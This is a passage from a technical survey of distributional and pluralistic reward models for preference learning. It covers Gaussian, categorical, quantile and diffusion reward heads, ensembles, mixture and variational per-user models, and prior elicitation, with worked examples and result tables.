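The Gaussian version of distributional preference learning, the method of Siththaranjan and colleagues, has a head with two outputs per response, a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. For each vote for A over B, training tries to reduce the loss

$$-\log\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

This is the negative logarithm of Thurstone's probability with zero correlation. Raising either standard deviation only pulls the predicted vote share towards 50%. If the means differ by 1, for example, the share is 76% when both standard deviations are 1 and 59% when both are 3. The model therefore learns a large standard deviation for a response whose votes stay close to even against both good and bad opponents. This can happen because voters are split into two opposed camps, or because the response is confusing and everyone answers erratically.

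Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on artificial options numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, an option's reward equaled its number. From 0.8 upwards, half the population valued an option at twice its number and the other half valued it at zero. The Gaussian version correctly gave the options above 0.8 a large variance. But a normal curve peaks at its mean, so the best fit for option 0.9 peaks near 0.9, while people's actual rewards are 1.8 and 0.

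Many preference datasets have only two responses per prompt, which leaves the standard deviations poorly determined. The vote share fixes the fraction inside Φ, but it doesn't show which of the two responses has the larger σ. The network has to learn this from votes on other prompts.

### Probabilities for fixed categories

The categorical version uses a fixed set of evenly spaced rewards u₁ to uₙ, and the head gives a probability pᵢ to each. The loss for a vote for A over B is

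$$-\log\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}p_i(A)\,p_j(B)\,w_{ij}$$

where w is 1 if uᵢ is greater than uⱼ, ½ if they are equal and 0 otherwise. The double sum is the probability that a reward drawn for A beats one drawn for B, with ties counting half.

This head can represent several peaks, as long as they are further apart than adjacent categories. It can also fit patterns of votes that the Gaussian head cannot. Suppose response A has rewards of 2, 4 and 9 with equal probability, B has 1, 6 and 8, and C has 3, 5 and 7. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 5/9. Under the Gaussian head, the response with the higher mean always wins a majority of votes, so this cycle is impossible.

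However, votes alone may not determine the shape of the predicted distribution. If votes on A and B split evenly, the loss is equally low when both responses have all their probability in the same category, when both spread it evenly, and when both put half at each end. Other parts of the training then determine which shape the model learns. Siththaranjan and colleagues added a small bonus for spreading probability out, which stabilised training but also means that some of the spread in the output comes from the bonus.

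A more recent categorical model, in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), adds no new head. It asks a language model for a rating from 1 to 9 and uses the model's probabilities for the nine digits. Its loss resembles the one above, except that ties count for nothing. When votes are evenly split, this makes putting both responses at 5 the worst solution, while one of the best puts A at 5 and splits B between 1 and 9. The model can therefore produce two peaks even when every voter was indifferent. The paper presents the ability to represent several peaks as a way to capture disagreement between annotators, but its main experiments test how well the model ranks responses and how well its confidence matches its accuracy.

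### Hidden objectives and harmful answers

The main experiment of Siththaranjan and colleagues used Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which annotators chose the more helpful response in one half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. If a reward model trains on both halves with no indication of which is which, the objective is hidden context. At first the models could infer the objective from the prompt, because the harmlessness half consisted mostly of attempts to provoke bad behaviour. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data under the opposite objective. The two "camps" in this experiment are two sets of instructions, and a language model supplied half of the labels.

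To measure the effect of hidden context, they computed

$$r^2=\frac{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(a)]}{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(a)]+\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2(a)]}$$

over responses a. This is the share of the variation in rewards that the response itself explains. For the Gaussian version, r² was 0.89 on helpfulness data, 0.77 on harmlessness data and 0.53 on the combined data. For the categorical version, the figures were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41.

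Both versions detected the mixing, but no fixed level of r² indicates hidden context. A value of 0.53 came from mixed objectives in one version and from a single objective in the other. Gaussian reward models have no fixed unit, but this does not affect r², because multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same number leaves it unchanged. However, r² also depends on how much the means vary between prompts, and people's votes do not determine this because people never compare responses to different prompts.

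The researchers then tested the models on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Each pair had one safe response and one harmful one. They scored responses first by the mean and then by the 1% quantile, the value that only 1% of the predicted distribution falls below. For a normal distribution this is μ − 2.33σ. For example, a harmful response with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 would score −1.33, below a safe response with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.3, which would score −0.70.

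| Model trained on the combined data | Harmful response preferred | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Gaussian, scored by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Gaussian, scored by 1% quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, scored by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, scored by 1% quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Both distributional models did worse than the standard one when scored by their means. The Gaussian version's gain over the standard model is therefore smaller than the fall from 30.5% to 20.3%. The standard model preferred the harmful response in 47 pairs, the Gaussian version in 38, and the categorical version in 25. The categorical version's advantage may come from the more flexible shape of its distribution, but the two versions also differed in the bonus for spreading probability out, so the experiment does not isolate the cause.

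### Finding pairs that divide annotators

Zhang and colleagues tested whether such models could identify real disagreements between annotators in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Their mean-variance model learns from every annotator's label, including ties and strength of preference. It treats a reward difference of less than 0.5 in either direction as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant preference. Training minimises the KL divergence between the predicted probabilities of these labels and the annotators' labels. The cut-offs set the scale of the standard deviation, much as threshold labels do. The model flags a pair as divisive when the two responses' mean rewards are close relative to their standard deviations.

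They also trained a model on HelpSteer2, which has scores for individual responses, to predict the share of annotators giving each of the five scores. They measure divisiveness by multiplying the predicted probabilities of the lowest and highest scores.

They evaluated detection with the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen divisive pair gets a higher divisiveness score than a randomly chosen non-divisive pair, so random guessing gives 0.5.

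| Model | AUROC, MultiPref | AUROC, HelpSteer2 | Accuracy, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, trained on all labels | 0.438 | 0.489 | 64.8% | 67.8% |
| Gaussian, 2023 loss | 0.549 | 0.573 | 53.3% | 57.4% |
| Gaussian, Zhang and colleagues' loss | 0.615 | 0.582 | 66.4% | 68.4% |
| Five categories | – | 0.648 | – | 65.9% |

The Bradley-Terry model was slightly worse than guessing at detecting disagreement, so a small gap between two ordinary rewards doesn't indicate that people disagree. The 2023 loss detected some disagreement but was much less accurate at predicting which response annotators preferred, a trade-off the new loss avoided.

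Even the best figure, 0.648, is modest. Suppose 15% of pairs are divisive, and the divisiveness scores of divisive and non-divisive pairs follow normal curves of equal width. If a developer flagged the 10% of pairs with the highest scores, about 30% of the flags would be correct. That is twice the rate of random flagging, and it may be good enough for choosing examples for people to review. Zhang and colleagues used the five-category model to choose prompts for review from WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests. Among the 50 prompts the model ranked as most divisive, they found 21 on which some chatbots complied and others refused, and 8 with an unclear task.

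*Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* reports similar results for ratings of offensiveness and hate speech. Across three datasets, the correlation between predicted and actual variance was about 0.3 to 0.45. Some models trained on the whole distribution of ratings predicted the variance better than models trained to predict it directly, possibly because variance computed from a few ratings is noisy. When raters agreed completely, the models rarely predicted zero variance.

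### Quantiles

A quantile head outputs the values below which, say, 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of ratings should fall. The standard loss for the quantile at level τ, given a prediction q and an actual rating r, is

$$\begin{cases}\tau\,(r-q) & \text{if } r\ge q\\(1-\tau)\,(q-r) & \text{if } r<q\end{cases}$$

For τ = 0.9, the loss per point is nine times as large for predicting too low as for predicting too high, so the best prediction is a value that about 90% of ratings fall below. Peaks in the distribution appear as quantiles that lie close together. If 40% of people rate a response 0 and 60% rate it 4, the quantiles up to 30% are all 0 and those from 50% upwards are all 4. The 40% quantile can be any value from 0 to 4, because they all have the same expected loss.

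A fixed grid of quantiles can miss a group smaller than the gaps between its levels. *Diffusion Reward Models* names two further weaknesses in QRM, a quantile reward model that Nicolai Dorka introduced in 2024. QRM's predicted quantiles can cross. For example, the 30% quantile can be higher than the 40% quantile, which is impossible in a real distribution. Its estimates are also unstable in the tails, where there are few ratings to learn from.

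### Samples from a diffusion model

The reward model in *Diffusion Reward Models* (September 2026) has no formula for the distribution. It generates samples from it, using the technique behind many image generators. A frozen language model of 7.5 billion parameters first turns the prompt and response into a vector. A small network of 12 million parameters then learns to remove noise from ratings. In training, the computer takes a real rating r₀, adds normal noise ε and gives the network

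$$r_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,r_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$$

where ᾱₜ sets how much of the rating survives at noise level t. The network predicts ε, and the loss is its squared error.

To score a new response, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in ten steps. If half of similar responses had ratings near 0 and half near 4, low starting values would drift towards 0 and high ones towards 4. Repeating this 32 times gives 32 scores, which can form two clusters. The main version learned from 569,000 examples with ratings on up to 19 attributes, such as helpfulness and coherence.

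The researchers compared the diffusion model's samples with repeated human ratings from HelpSteer2. They used the Wasserstein distance, the average distance one would have to move probability along the rating scale to turn one distribution into the other. For helpfulness, the distance was 0.804 points for the diffusion model and 1.032 for a "global Gaussian". The global Gaussian is a weak baseline because it uses the same normal curve for every response. Beating it shows that the diffusion model adapts to the response, but a Gaussian head would too, so the result doesn't show that extra peaks help. For correctness ratings, the diffusion model again had the lowest Wasserstein distance, but on the two other measures of distance it did worse than a baseline that predicts the overall distribution of human ratings for every response.

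The distance also stays well above zero when there are few raters. Suppose every response had the same single-peaked distribution, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 for the five scores. With three raters per response, even a model that predicted this distribution exactly would have an average distance of 0.70.

The model's output had several separate clusters for 37.6% of responses whose human helpfulness scores differed by at most one point. This figure rose to 55.5% where scores differed by two or more points and to 63.2% where there were both low and high scores. Multiple clusters are therefore some evidence of disagreement, but they are also common when raters nearly agree. Given how often HelpSteer2 scores differ by two or more points, about 47% of the outputs with several clusters were for responses where the raters nearly agreed. Some of these outputs may be correct,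 since three raters drawn at random from a population split evenly between two views will all hold the same view a quarter of the time.

Another reason for caution is that sampling settings that rank responses well may distort the shape of the distribution. At each step, the model multiplies by 7 the difference between its prediction for this response and its prediction for an unspecified one. A factor of 1 would aim at the distribution the network has learned, but it lowers accuracy on RewardBench v2, a test of ranking responses, from 65.6% to 57.6%. Using 100 steps instead of 10 should follow the learned process more closely, but it lowers accuracy to 49.4%.

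The diffusion model averaged 66.2 across six benchmark scores, and 65.9 over ten runs with different random seeds. URM, a Gaussian reward model of similar size, averaged 66.1, but it used a different language model and different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the output head. ArmoRM, a single-score model trained on the same ratings as the diffusion model, averaged 62.3. But the best single-score model of similar size reached 76.9, so factors other than the form of the output matter more for these benchmarks.

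The predicted spread was useful in practice. When the researchers discarded the 30% of decisions with the most uncertainty, accuracy on the rest rose by an average of 2.8 percentage points across five tasks with checkable answers. Subtracting 0.4 standard deviations from each response's mean score improved the choice of the best response by less than 0.4 points. A Gaussian head could also supply the numbers both methods need, so these gains don't show that extra peaks help.

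A second version of the diffusion model learns from votes. Because votes have no numerical rating to add noise to, the researchers gave the preferred response a target score of +0.5 and the rejected response −0.5. They also added a Bradley-Terry loss, which trains the model to score the preferred response higher. A response that wins half its votes therefore has a target of +0.5 half the time and −0.5 the other half, whether its voters are divided or indifferent.

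### Why separate distributions can miss a disagreement

Even a perfect distribution for every response would leave out something important. Consider two populations rating responses A and B:

| Population | Half the people | The other half | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed tastes | A +1, B −1 | A −1, B +1 | +2 or −2 |
| Lenient and strict raters | A +1, B +1 | A −1, B −1 | 0 for everybody |

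In each population, half the people rate A +1 and half rate it −1, and the same is true of B. Any model that scores A and B separately must give the same output for both populations. But people with opposed tastes disagree strongly about which response is better, while the lenient and strict raters have no preference between them.

The missing information is how a person's two ratings go together:

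$$\mathrm{Var}(r_A-r_B)=\mathrm{Var}(r_A)+\mathrm{Var}(r_B)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_A,r_B)$$

Each rating has variance 1. The covariance between the ratings of A and B is −1 for opposed tastes and +1 for lenient and strict raters, so the variance of their difference is 4 in the first population and 0 in the second. Both losses of distributional preference learning assume that the two rewards are independent, which sets the covariance to 0 and the variance of the difference to 2. This assumption implies a population in which a quarter of people strongly prefer A, a quarter strongly prefer B and half are indifferent, which matches neither of the two populations.

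More flexible distributions do not solve this problem. The diffusion model draws all 19 attributes of a response together, but it still draws A's ratings separately from B's. Zhang and colleagues partly address the problem by including a correlation between A's and B's scores during training. They set it to the share of annotators who called the pair a tie, multiplied by a constant between 0 and 1. This correlation can approximate the effect of lenient and strict raters, but it can't represent opposed tastes, which require a negative correlation. The model also doesn't predict the correlation for new pairs, so its test for divisiveness uses only each response's mean and standard deviation. It could therefore flag a pair just because some raters are stricter than others.

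To distinguish the two populations, a model has to consider both responses together or keep track of whose rewards it is predicting.

### Why ensembles measure something else

An ensemble's standard deviation comes from differences between trained models, not between people. *RewardUQ* (February 2026) tests one design in which several small networks start from different random parameters and learn from the same votes, each with an ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. One penalty keeps each network near its starting parameters, so that the networks remain different where data are scarce. Another keeps rewards centred on zero. Without it, the networks' rewards could differ by arbitrary constants, which would inflate the standard deviation without affecting the predicted votes.

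Let Y be 1 if a voter picks A and 0 otherwise, and let θ stand for the parameters of a plausible model. The variance of a vote then has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y)=\mathrm{Var}_\theta\big(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid\theta]\big)+\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid\theta)\big]$$

The left-hand term in the sum is the epistemic part, the variation between models' predictions, which an ensemble estimates. If two equal groups, one preferring A and the other B, cast enough votes, every network should learn a reward difference of zero and predict a 50% share for each option. The epistemic part is then 0, and the other part, which combines disagreement with response noise, is 0.25. The ensemble's small standard deviation correctly reflects low uncertainty about the even split, but it does not mean that people agree.

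*RewardUQ* also tests a method related to the Laplace approximation, which makes the point even more clearly. It describes each response by a vector z and computes the uncertainty of its reward as

$$u=\sqrt{z^\top H^{-1}z},\qquad H=\lambda I+\sum(z_A-z_B)(z_A-z_B)^\top$$

where the sum runs over all comparisons in the dataset, I is the identity matrix and λ is a constant that reflects the prior. The formula depends on which responses people compared, but not on which ones they chose. Suppose z is a single number that differs by 1 between two summaries, and λ is 1. After 400 votes, the uncertainty about their reward difference is 1/√401, or about 0.05, whether the votes split 200–200 or 400–0.

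This version leaves out a weight for each comparison to save computation. Restoring the weight would not help detect disagreement, because it is largest when the model predicts an even split. Divided votes would then reduce the reported uncertainty faster than lopsided ones.

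## Learning separate rewards for groups and individuals

A model with a separate reward function for each group or person can distinguish opposed tastes from differences in strictness, because it scores both responses in a comparison with the same group's or person's reward function.

### Assigning people to groups

Expectation-maximization (EM) is the usual way to fit a mixture when the data do not record who belongs to which group. It starts from a guess at each group's rewards and share of the population, then alternates two steps. The expectation step computes the probability that person i belongs to group k:

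$$z_{ik}=\frac{\pi_k\,P(\text{answers of } i\mid k)}{\sum_j \pi_j\,P(\text{answers of } i\mid j)}$$

where π_k is the group's current share. The maximization step refits each group's rewards, counting person i's answers with weight z_ik, and sets the group's new share to the average of z_ik. *Modeling Preferences* (2023) applies these steps to rankings and ratings, with an added prior on the shares.

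Suppose the camps are at +3 and −3, each user chooses between a long and a short summary for each of four articles, and the initial guesses are +1 and −1. Under these guesses, a user who picks the long summary three times out of four has an 88% probability of belonging to the first group. With many users, the first round moves the guesses to ±2.56, the second to ±2.99 and the third to ±3.00.

If every user votes only once, the guesses never change, because +1 and −1 fit an even split as well as +3 and −3 do. The loop also gets stuck if both guesses start at 0, since every user then belongs equally to both groups. *Mix- and MoE-DPO* (2025), which trains mixtures of language models with a variational form of EM, proves only that the procedure converges to a stationary point, and the points where the loop gets stuck are also stationary. The result therefore depends on the starting guesses, which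 Aouad and colleagues draw at random around the estimate of an ordinary single-reward model.

They also simplify the expectation step, following *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024), by assigning each user entirely to the group that best explains that user's answers. This can produce groups that don't exist. Suppose all users are indifferent and make four choices each. Users who happened to pick "long" more often go into one group, the rest go into the other, and ties are assigned at random. The first group picked the long summary 69% of the time, so its fitted reward difference is 0.79, and the other group's is −0.79. Another round gives the same groups. If users are instead assigned to groups by probability, reward differences that start at ±1 move to ±0.64, then ±0.51, and slowly approach zero.

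With many options, two users may never answer the same question. A hundred options make 4,950 pairs, so two users who each compare 50 random pairs have half a pair in common on average. In *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2015) replace each user's comparisons with one number per option, its wins minus its losses. The two users would then have about 40 options in common. Wu and colleagues cluster users by these numbers and fit a Bradley-Terry model to each cluster. If there are about as many users as options, the comparisons needed from each user grow roughly with the square of the number of groups. A few misassigned users have little effect on the fitted rewards. However, the theory assumes groups of equal size, so it gives no guarantee for a small minority.

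### Two rewards from rankings

In *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*, Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) learn separate rewards without knowing who gave each answer, by asking for more informative answers. In their main experiments, each answer is a ranking of six robot trajectories by one of two unidentified experts. Each expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features, and the rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model. They chose not to group the data by person, partly because one person's preferences can change. For example, a usually timid driver may drive aggressively when in a hurry.

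Instead of EM, they sample from the posterior over both experts' weights and shares. They run 100 Metropolis-Hastings chains and keep only the last state of each, because a single chain covers the posterior's peaks less evenly. To choose the next question, they look for the six trajectories whose ranking X would reveal most about the parameters Θ:

$$I(X;\Theta)=H(X)-\mathbb{E}_\Theta\big[H(X\mid\Theta)\big]$$

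H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. A question scores highest when the learner cannot predict its answer but each plausible set of parameters gives a confident prediction. A question that is hard for the experts themselves scores low.

They tested the method on people in two studies. In the first, 24 participants ranked trajectories in a simulated moon-landing game under one of two instructions, to land softly or to stay in the air as long as possible. The learner did not see the instructions. In the second, 13 pairs of people ranked videos of a robot putting a banana on one of three shelves, according to their own preferences. Choosing questions with the method took about 35% fewer rankings in the game, and 10% fewer with the robot, to match the final accuracy of random questions.

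Myers and colleagues also compared two rewards with one. In simulations with 100 pairs of experts, the two-reward learner's error fell over 15 rankings, while the median error of the single-reward learner stayed roughly constant. That result is partly built in, because the error measures the distance from one set of weights to both experts' weights, and no single set can match both. The data from people give a better test, the average log-likelihood of new rankings (higher is better):

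| Learner | Moon-landing game | Robot and shelves |
|---|---|---|
| One reward | −8.23 | −5.21 |
| Two rewards | −5.91 | −4.70 |

The difference was statistically significant in the game but not with the robot (p = 0.11). The single-reward learner was also a weak baseline. It added up the features of everyone's top choices and rescaled the total to a fixed length. Treating all 720 orders of six trajectories as equally likely would score −6.58, so in the game this learner did worse than guessing. Learning two rewards improved on guessing by about 0.7 in the game, compared with 2.3 over the single-reward learner.

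### A continuous variable for each user

Variational preference learning (VPL), the method of Poddar and colleagues, needs no fixed number of groups. An encoder network reads several of a user's choices and outputs the mean and variance of a normal distribution q over that user's variable z. A decoder network takes a response and a value of z and returns a reward. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q}\big[\log P(\text{choices}\mid z)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,N(0,I)\big)$$

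The first term measures how well z predicts the user's choices, and the second penalises distributions far from a standard normal prior.

A decoder that switches sharply near z = 0 can turn a normally distributed z into separate reward groups. Let x be the reward for long minus the reward for short. If z is standard normal across users and the decoder has learned x = 3 tanh(5z), 87% of users have x above 2 or below −2, most of them close to +3 or −3. With x = 3z, only half of users would be outside that range. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026) describes a version with a linear map like this, so a normal z can only shift choice scores by normally distributed amounts.

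The users' variables need not be normally distributed either, because the KL penalty is often tiny. Moving one user's mean from 0 to 2 in one dimension adds 2 to the KL divergence. At β = 0.000003, a value used in later tests of VPL, this raises the loss by 0.000006, while predicting a choice with certainty instead of at 50% lowers it by 0.69. The encoder can therefore place two types of user far apart, and Poddar and colleagues' plots show such clusters.

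Before a user has answered any questions, the system has only the prior over z. Setting z to its mean, 0, would give x = 0 in the example, a reward almost nobody has. Using only the mean can therefore produce the compromise that the decoder can avoid. Drawing many values of z and computing x for each gives rewards from both camps.

Poddar and colleagues tested VPL on language data with simulated users, each of whom judged responses by one attribute, such as helpfulness or honesty. They removed pairs of responses on which all user types agreed. Using GPT-2, a small language model, VPL predicted 74.8% of choices with two types of user and 61.5% with four, compared with 49.8% and 53.5% for a single reward. The encoder received between two and eight answers per user. In simulated control tasks, choosing informative questions halved the number needed.

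### When the network ignores the user

The decoder can also learn to ignore z. If z does not help prediction, the encoder can reduce the penalty to zero by returning the prior for every user. The model then assigns all users the same rewards and again fails to represent their disagreement. This problem, called posterior collapse, is well known in other encoder-decoder models.

*Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) reports this collapse in VPL. Kim and Kim attribute it to noisy choices, to the difficulty of compressing long texts into z, and to a decoder that can predict many choices from the prompt and response alone. They measure collapse by the share of "active units", the dimensions of z whose mean varies noticeably between users. On data with four types of user, VPL had no active units at any of three values of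 β. Weakening the penalty by lowering β did not prevent collapse. With two types of user, VPL collapsed at the smallest β but not at the middle one.

Their remedy begins with an imaginary opposite for each user, made by swapping the chosen and rejected response in every pair. When VPL works, they noticed, the swap reverses the sign of the mean μ and leaves the variance unchanged. They add a loss that encourages this pattern. Its main part is

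$$\tfrac12\big(1+\cos(\mu,\mu_{\text{swap}})\big)$$

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two means. The loss is 0 when the means are opposite and close to 1 when they are the same, so an encoder that ignores the choices pays for it. Two further changes transform the normal distribution over z into a more flexible one, which can have several peaks, and let the decoder give z more weight when the user's preferences are clear. Training takes less than 2% longer.

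The results below are for a language model with eight billion parameters and β = 0.000003:

| Data | Single reward, accuracy | VPL, accuracy | VPL, active units | Swap-guided, accuracy | Swap-guided, active units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two types of user | 62.6% | 62.7% | 91% | 63.7% | 97% |
| Four types of user | 57.4% | 57.1% | 0% | 62.2% | 96% |

Swap guidance reached 61.5% to 62.5% on the four-type data across both model sizes and all values of β, with 77% to 96% of units active. VPL stayed near 57%, no better than a single reward.

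Active units alone don't show that a model has captured disagreement. On the two-type data, VPL had 91% of its units active but was barely more accurate than a single reward. The swap loss also encourages the encoder to respond to any choices, even random ones, so the accuracy gain is better evidence. That gain is clear with four types but only about one percentage point with two. All these users are simulated. A single reward reaches 62.6% accuracy on the two-type data, which suggests that the two types often agree.

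### Sets of rewards that match the vote shares

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, do not try to recover the true groups, since anonymous votes cannot identify them in general. They look for any set of reward models that reproduces the votes. If model j has weight α_j, the set's predicted share for A over B is

$$\hat p(A,B)=\sum_j \alpha_j\,\mathbf 1\big[r_j(A)>r_j(B)\big]$$

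which is the total weight of the models that prefer A. The set is pairwise calibrated if this matches the share of people who prefer A on every pair, and the error ε is the average squared difference.

A small set of rewards can be nearly calibrated. If we used the rewards of k people drawn at random, the expected squared error on any pair would be at most 1/(4k), so some set of 25 rewards has an average squared error of 0.01 or less, however large the population. But Halpern and colleagues prove that finding an exactly calibrated set is NP-hard, even for a single prompt with known vote shares. In practice, they train one model on the vote shares, train the next on the remaining error, readjust the weights and repeat.

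On four datasets, sets of two to four models had a lower error than any single deterministic reward could achieve. This is a weak comparison, because a deterministic reward must predict a share of 0 or 1. If 60% of people prefer A, a deterministic reward has a squared error of at least 0.16, whereas one Bradley-Terry model can predict 60% exactly. A calibrated set is still useful because a developer can train a separate chatbot on each reward, and either let users choose among the chatbots or show users several answers.

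These rewards may not match anyone's views. Suppose votes between long and short summaries split evenly on both a sports article and a science article. One calibrated set has a model that prefers long summaries of both articles and another that prefers short summaries of both. A second set has a model that prefers a long summary for sports and a short one for science, and another with the reverse preferences. Both sets fit the votes perfectly, and they would still fit if all the voters were indifferent and chose at random. In that case, the two opposed models in either set would represent groups that do not exist.

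Calibration is also insensitive to small minorities. If 5% of people disagree with everyone else on every pair, a set of rewards that leaves them out has an error of only 0.05², or 0.0025. Halpern and colleagues show that one can remove "outlier" rewards, which disagree with the population far more than necessary, without much loss of calibration. They intend this as protection against extreme views. But a reward for the 5% disagrees with 95% of people, while the majority's reward disagrees with only 5%, so the same rule could remove the reward of a minority whose views are not extreme.

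### Directions from an anonymous crowd

In *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026) learn from a crowd's anonymous votes between pairs of trajectories, then adapt a simulated robot or vehicle to a new user. They represent each trajectory as a vector and assume that everyone's reward is approximately a weighted sum of a few shared directions. To find these directions, they subtract the rejected trajectory's vector from the preferred one's in every vote and apply principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the differences vary most. The developer sets the number of directions in advance. The new user then answers 15 to 250 questions, depending on the task, and the method weights each direction and its opposite by how well each explains those answers.

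This does not contradict the limits on anonymous data, because the method makes little use of the crowd's votes. Reversing a vote changes the sign of a difference vector d but not the product ddᵀ, which PCA averages. Votes affect the directions only through the mean of the difference vectors, which PCA subtracts first and which is zero when the crowd splits into two equal and opposite camps. The anonymous version also learns its trajectory vectors without the votes. The method therefore uses the crowd's data mainly to learn how trajectories differ, and it gets the preferences from the new user's answers.

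Kalra and colleagues also tested a version that uses annotators' identities to learn the trajectory vectors. In a simulated kitchen, each user wanted the robot to do one particular task, such as opening the microwave:

| Possible tasks | Accuracy, anonymous | Accuracy, with identities | Robot's success rate, anonymous | Robot's success rate, with identities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90.4% | 100% | 33.4% | 83.4% |
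| 3 | 82.7% | 84.1% | 24.3% | 79.9% |
| 4 | 72.2% | 78.4% | 4.6% | 66.1% |

With four tasks, anonymity lowered accuracy in predicting choices by six percentage points and success in carrying them out by more than 60. The anonymous method predicted choices much better than VPL, which scored 51.7%, but VPL's robot succeeded more often, at 10.3%. VPL was also handicapped by a limit on answers per user. Kalra and colleagues saw it collapse when it received more, so they gave it 20 in the kitchen and only one in a task with a humanoid robot.

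### How many groups, and how many answers

Most of these methods need the number of groups or directions in advance. *Modeling Preferences* instead uses a mixture of finite mixtures, a model with a prior on the number of groups. Setting the number too high may do less harm than setting it to one. When Myers and colleagues simulated five experts and fitted one, three, five or seven rewards, only the single reward predicted rankings significantly worse. Extra groups are riskier when a developer interprets them as real communities.

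The Bayesian information criterion, a common rule for choosing the number of groups, accepts an extra parameter only if it raises the log-likelihood by at least half the logarithm of the sample size. Suppose one group has x = 1, the other has x = −1, and each user answers four times. If the groups are equal in size, the rule will typically detect both with about 30 users. If the second group makes up 5% of the population, detecting both takes about 720 users, of whom 36 belong to the minority. With fewer users, the rule would usually select a single group and treat the minority's answers as noise.

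Collecting more answers per person helps more than recruiting more people. With eight answers each, about 100 users are enough to detect the 5% minority, which reduces the total from about 2,900 answers to 800. But each user has to do more work, and personalisation also requires answers from every new user. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026), a more recent method related to VPL, still infers each person's reward from a reference set of that person's own comparisons.

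## Eliciting a distribution without fixing its shape

The methods described so far use people's choices to infer what they want. Statisticians who want to know someone's beliefs usually ask for probabilities instead. In prior elicitation, an analyst asks an expert questions such as "How likely is it that fewer than 35% of patients will respond to this drug?" and turns the answers into a prior for a statistical model. *Prior knowledge elicitation* (Mikkola, Martin and colleagues, 2021) traces the practice to the 1960s but reports that only a tiny fraction of people who build probabilistic models use its tools.

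An expert can answer only a few such questions, which is not enough to determine a curve. Analysts therefore usually choose a parametric family and find the member that best matches the answers. The software package *bayprior* (2026) offers six families (beta, normal, gamma, log-normal, exponential and Weibull), none of which can have two peaks inside its range.

Oakley and O'Hagan (2007), in *Uncertainty in Prior Elicitations*, find two faults in this practice. It forces the expert's beliefs into the chosen family, which can produce the wrong shape. It also ignores the many other distributions that would fit the same answers equally well. A single fitted curve doesn't show this remaining uncertainty, so the analyst becomes overconfident.

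### Treating the expert's curve as unknown

Oakley and O'Hagan treat elicitation as a statistical problem, with the expert's density f as the unknown and the expert's answers as the data. The analyst begins with a Gaussian process prior over curves, which makes the heights of f at any finite set of points jointly normal. The prior's mean is a normal density g, and its covariance function makes heights at nearby points similar, so smooth curves are more probable than jagged ones.

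Suppose the expert states the probability P_j that the quantity lies below a threshold t_j. This is the area under f to the left of t_j. An area is in effect a sum of heights, and sums of jointly normal quantities are normal, so the analyst can use the standard formula for updating a normal distribution. For a given g, the expected height of the curve at x becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid P]=g(x)+c(x)^\top K^{-1}(P-G)$$

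where P contains the expert's answers and G the probabilities that g implies at the same thresholds. K contains the covariances between the areas, and c(x) the covariances between those areas and the height at x. If the answers are exactly what g implies, the correction is zero and the analyst's best guess remains normal. Otherwise the curve bends away from g to match the answers. If the analyst considers the answers imprecise, adding an error variance to the diagonal of K lets the curve miss them slightly.

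The update gives a distribution over curves, from which the analyst can draw plausible densities. A Gaussian process allows negative heights, so the analyst has to discard draws that fall below zero. The remaining curves all fit the stated probabilities but distribute probability differently between the thresholds.

### Seven answers that reveal two peaks

Oakley and O'Hagan tested the method on an imaginary expert whose belief was the 40/60 density used earlier, 0.4 N(−2, 1) + 0.6 N(1, 2). The method received seven cumulative probabilities, at −3, −2 and so on up to 3, and recovered both peaks. The normal distribution with the same mean and variance would have given very similar answers:

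| Threshold | Probability below it, true density | Probability below it, normal | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 6.5% | 7.4% | −1 |
| −2 | 21.0% | 17.7% | +3 |
| −1 | 38.4% | 34.0% | +4 |
| 0 | 53.5% | 54.1% | −1 |
| 1 | 69.9% | 73.2% | −3 |
| 2 | 85.6% | 87.2% | −2 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 95.1% | 0 |

The largest gap is about 0.04, or four percentage points. An expert who rounds to the nearest 5% can be off by 2.5 points, so an analyst who glanced at these columns might well accept the normal curve. The misfit is easier to see in the probabilities of the intervals between thresholds:

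| Interval | True density | Normal | True density, from cumulative answers rounded to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 to −2 | 14.5% | 10.2% | 15% |
| −2 to −1 | 17.4% | 16.3% | 20% |
| −1 to 0 | 15.1% | 20.1% | 15% |
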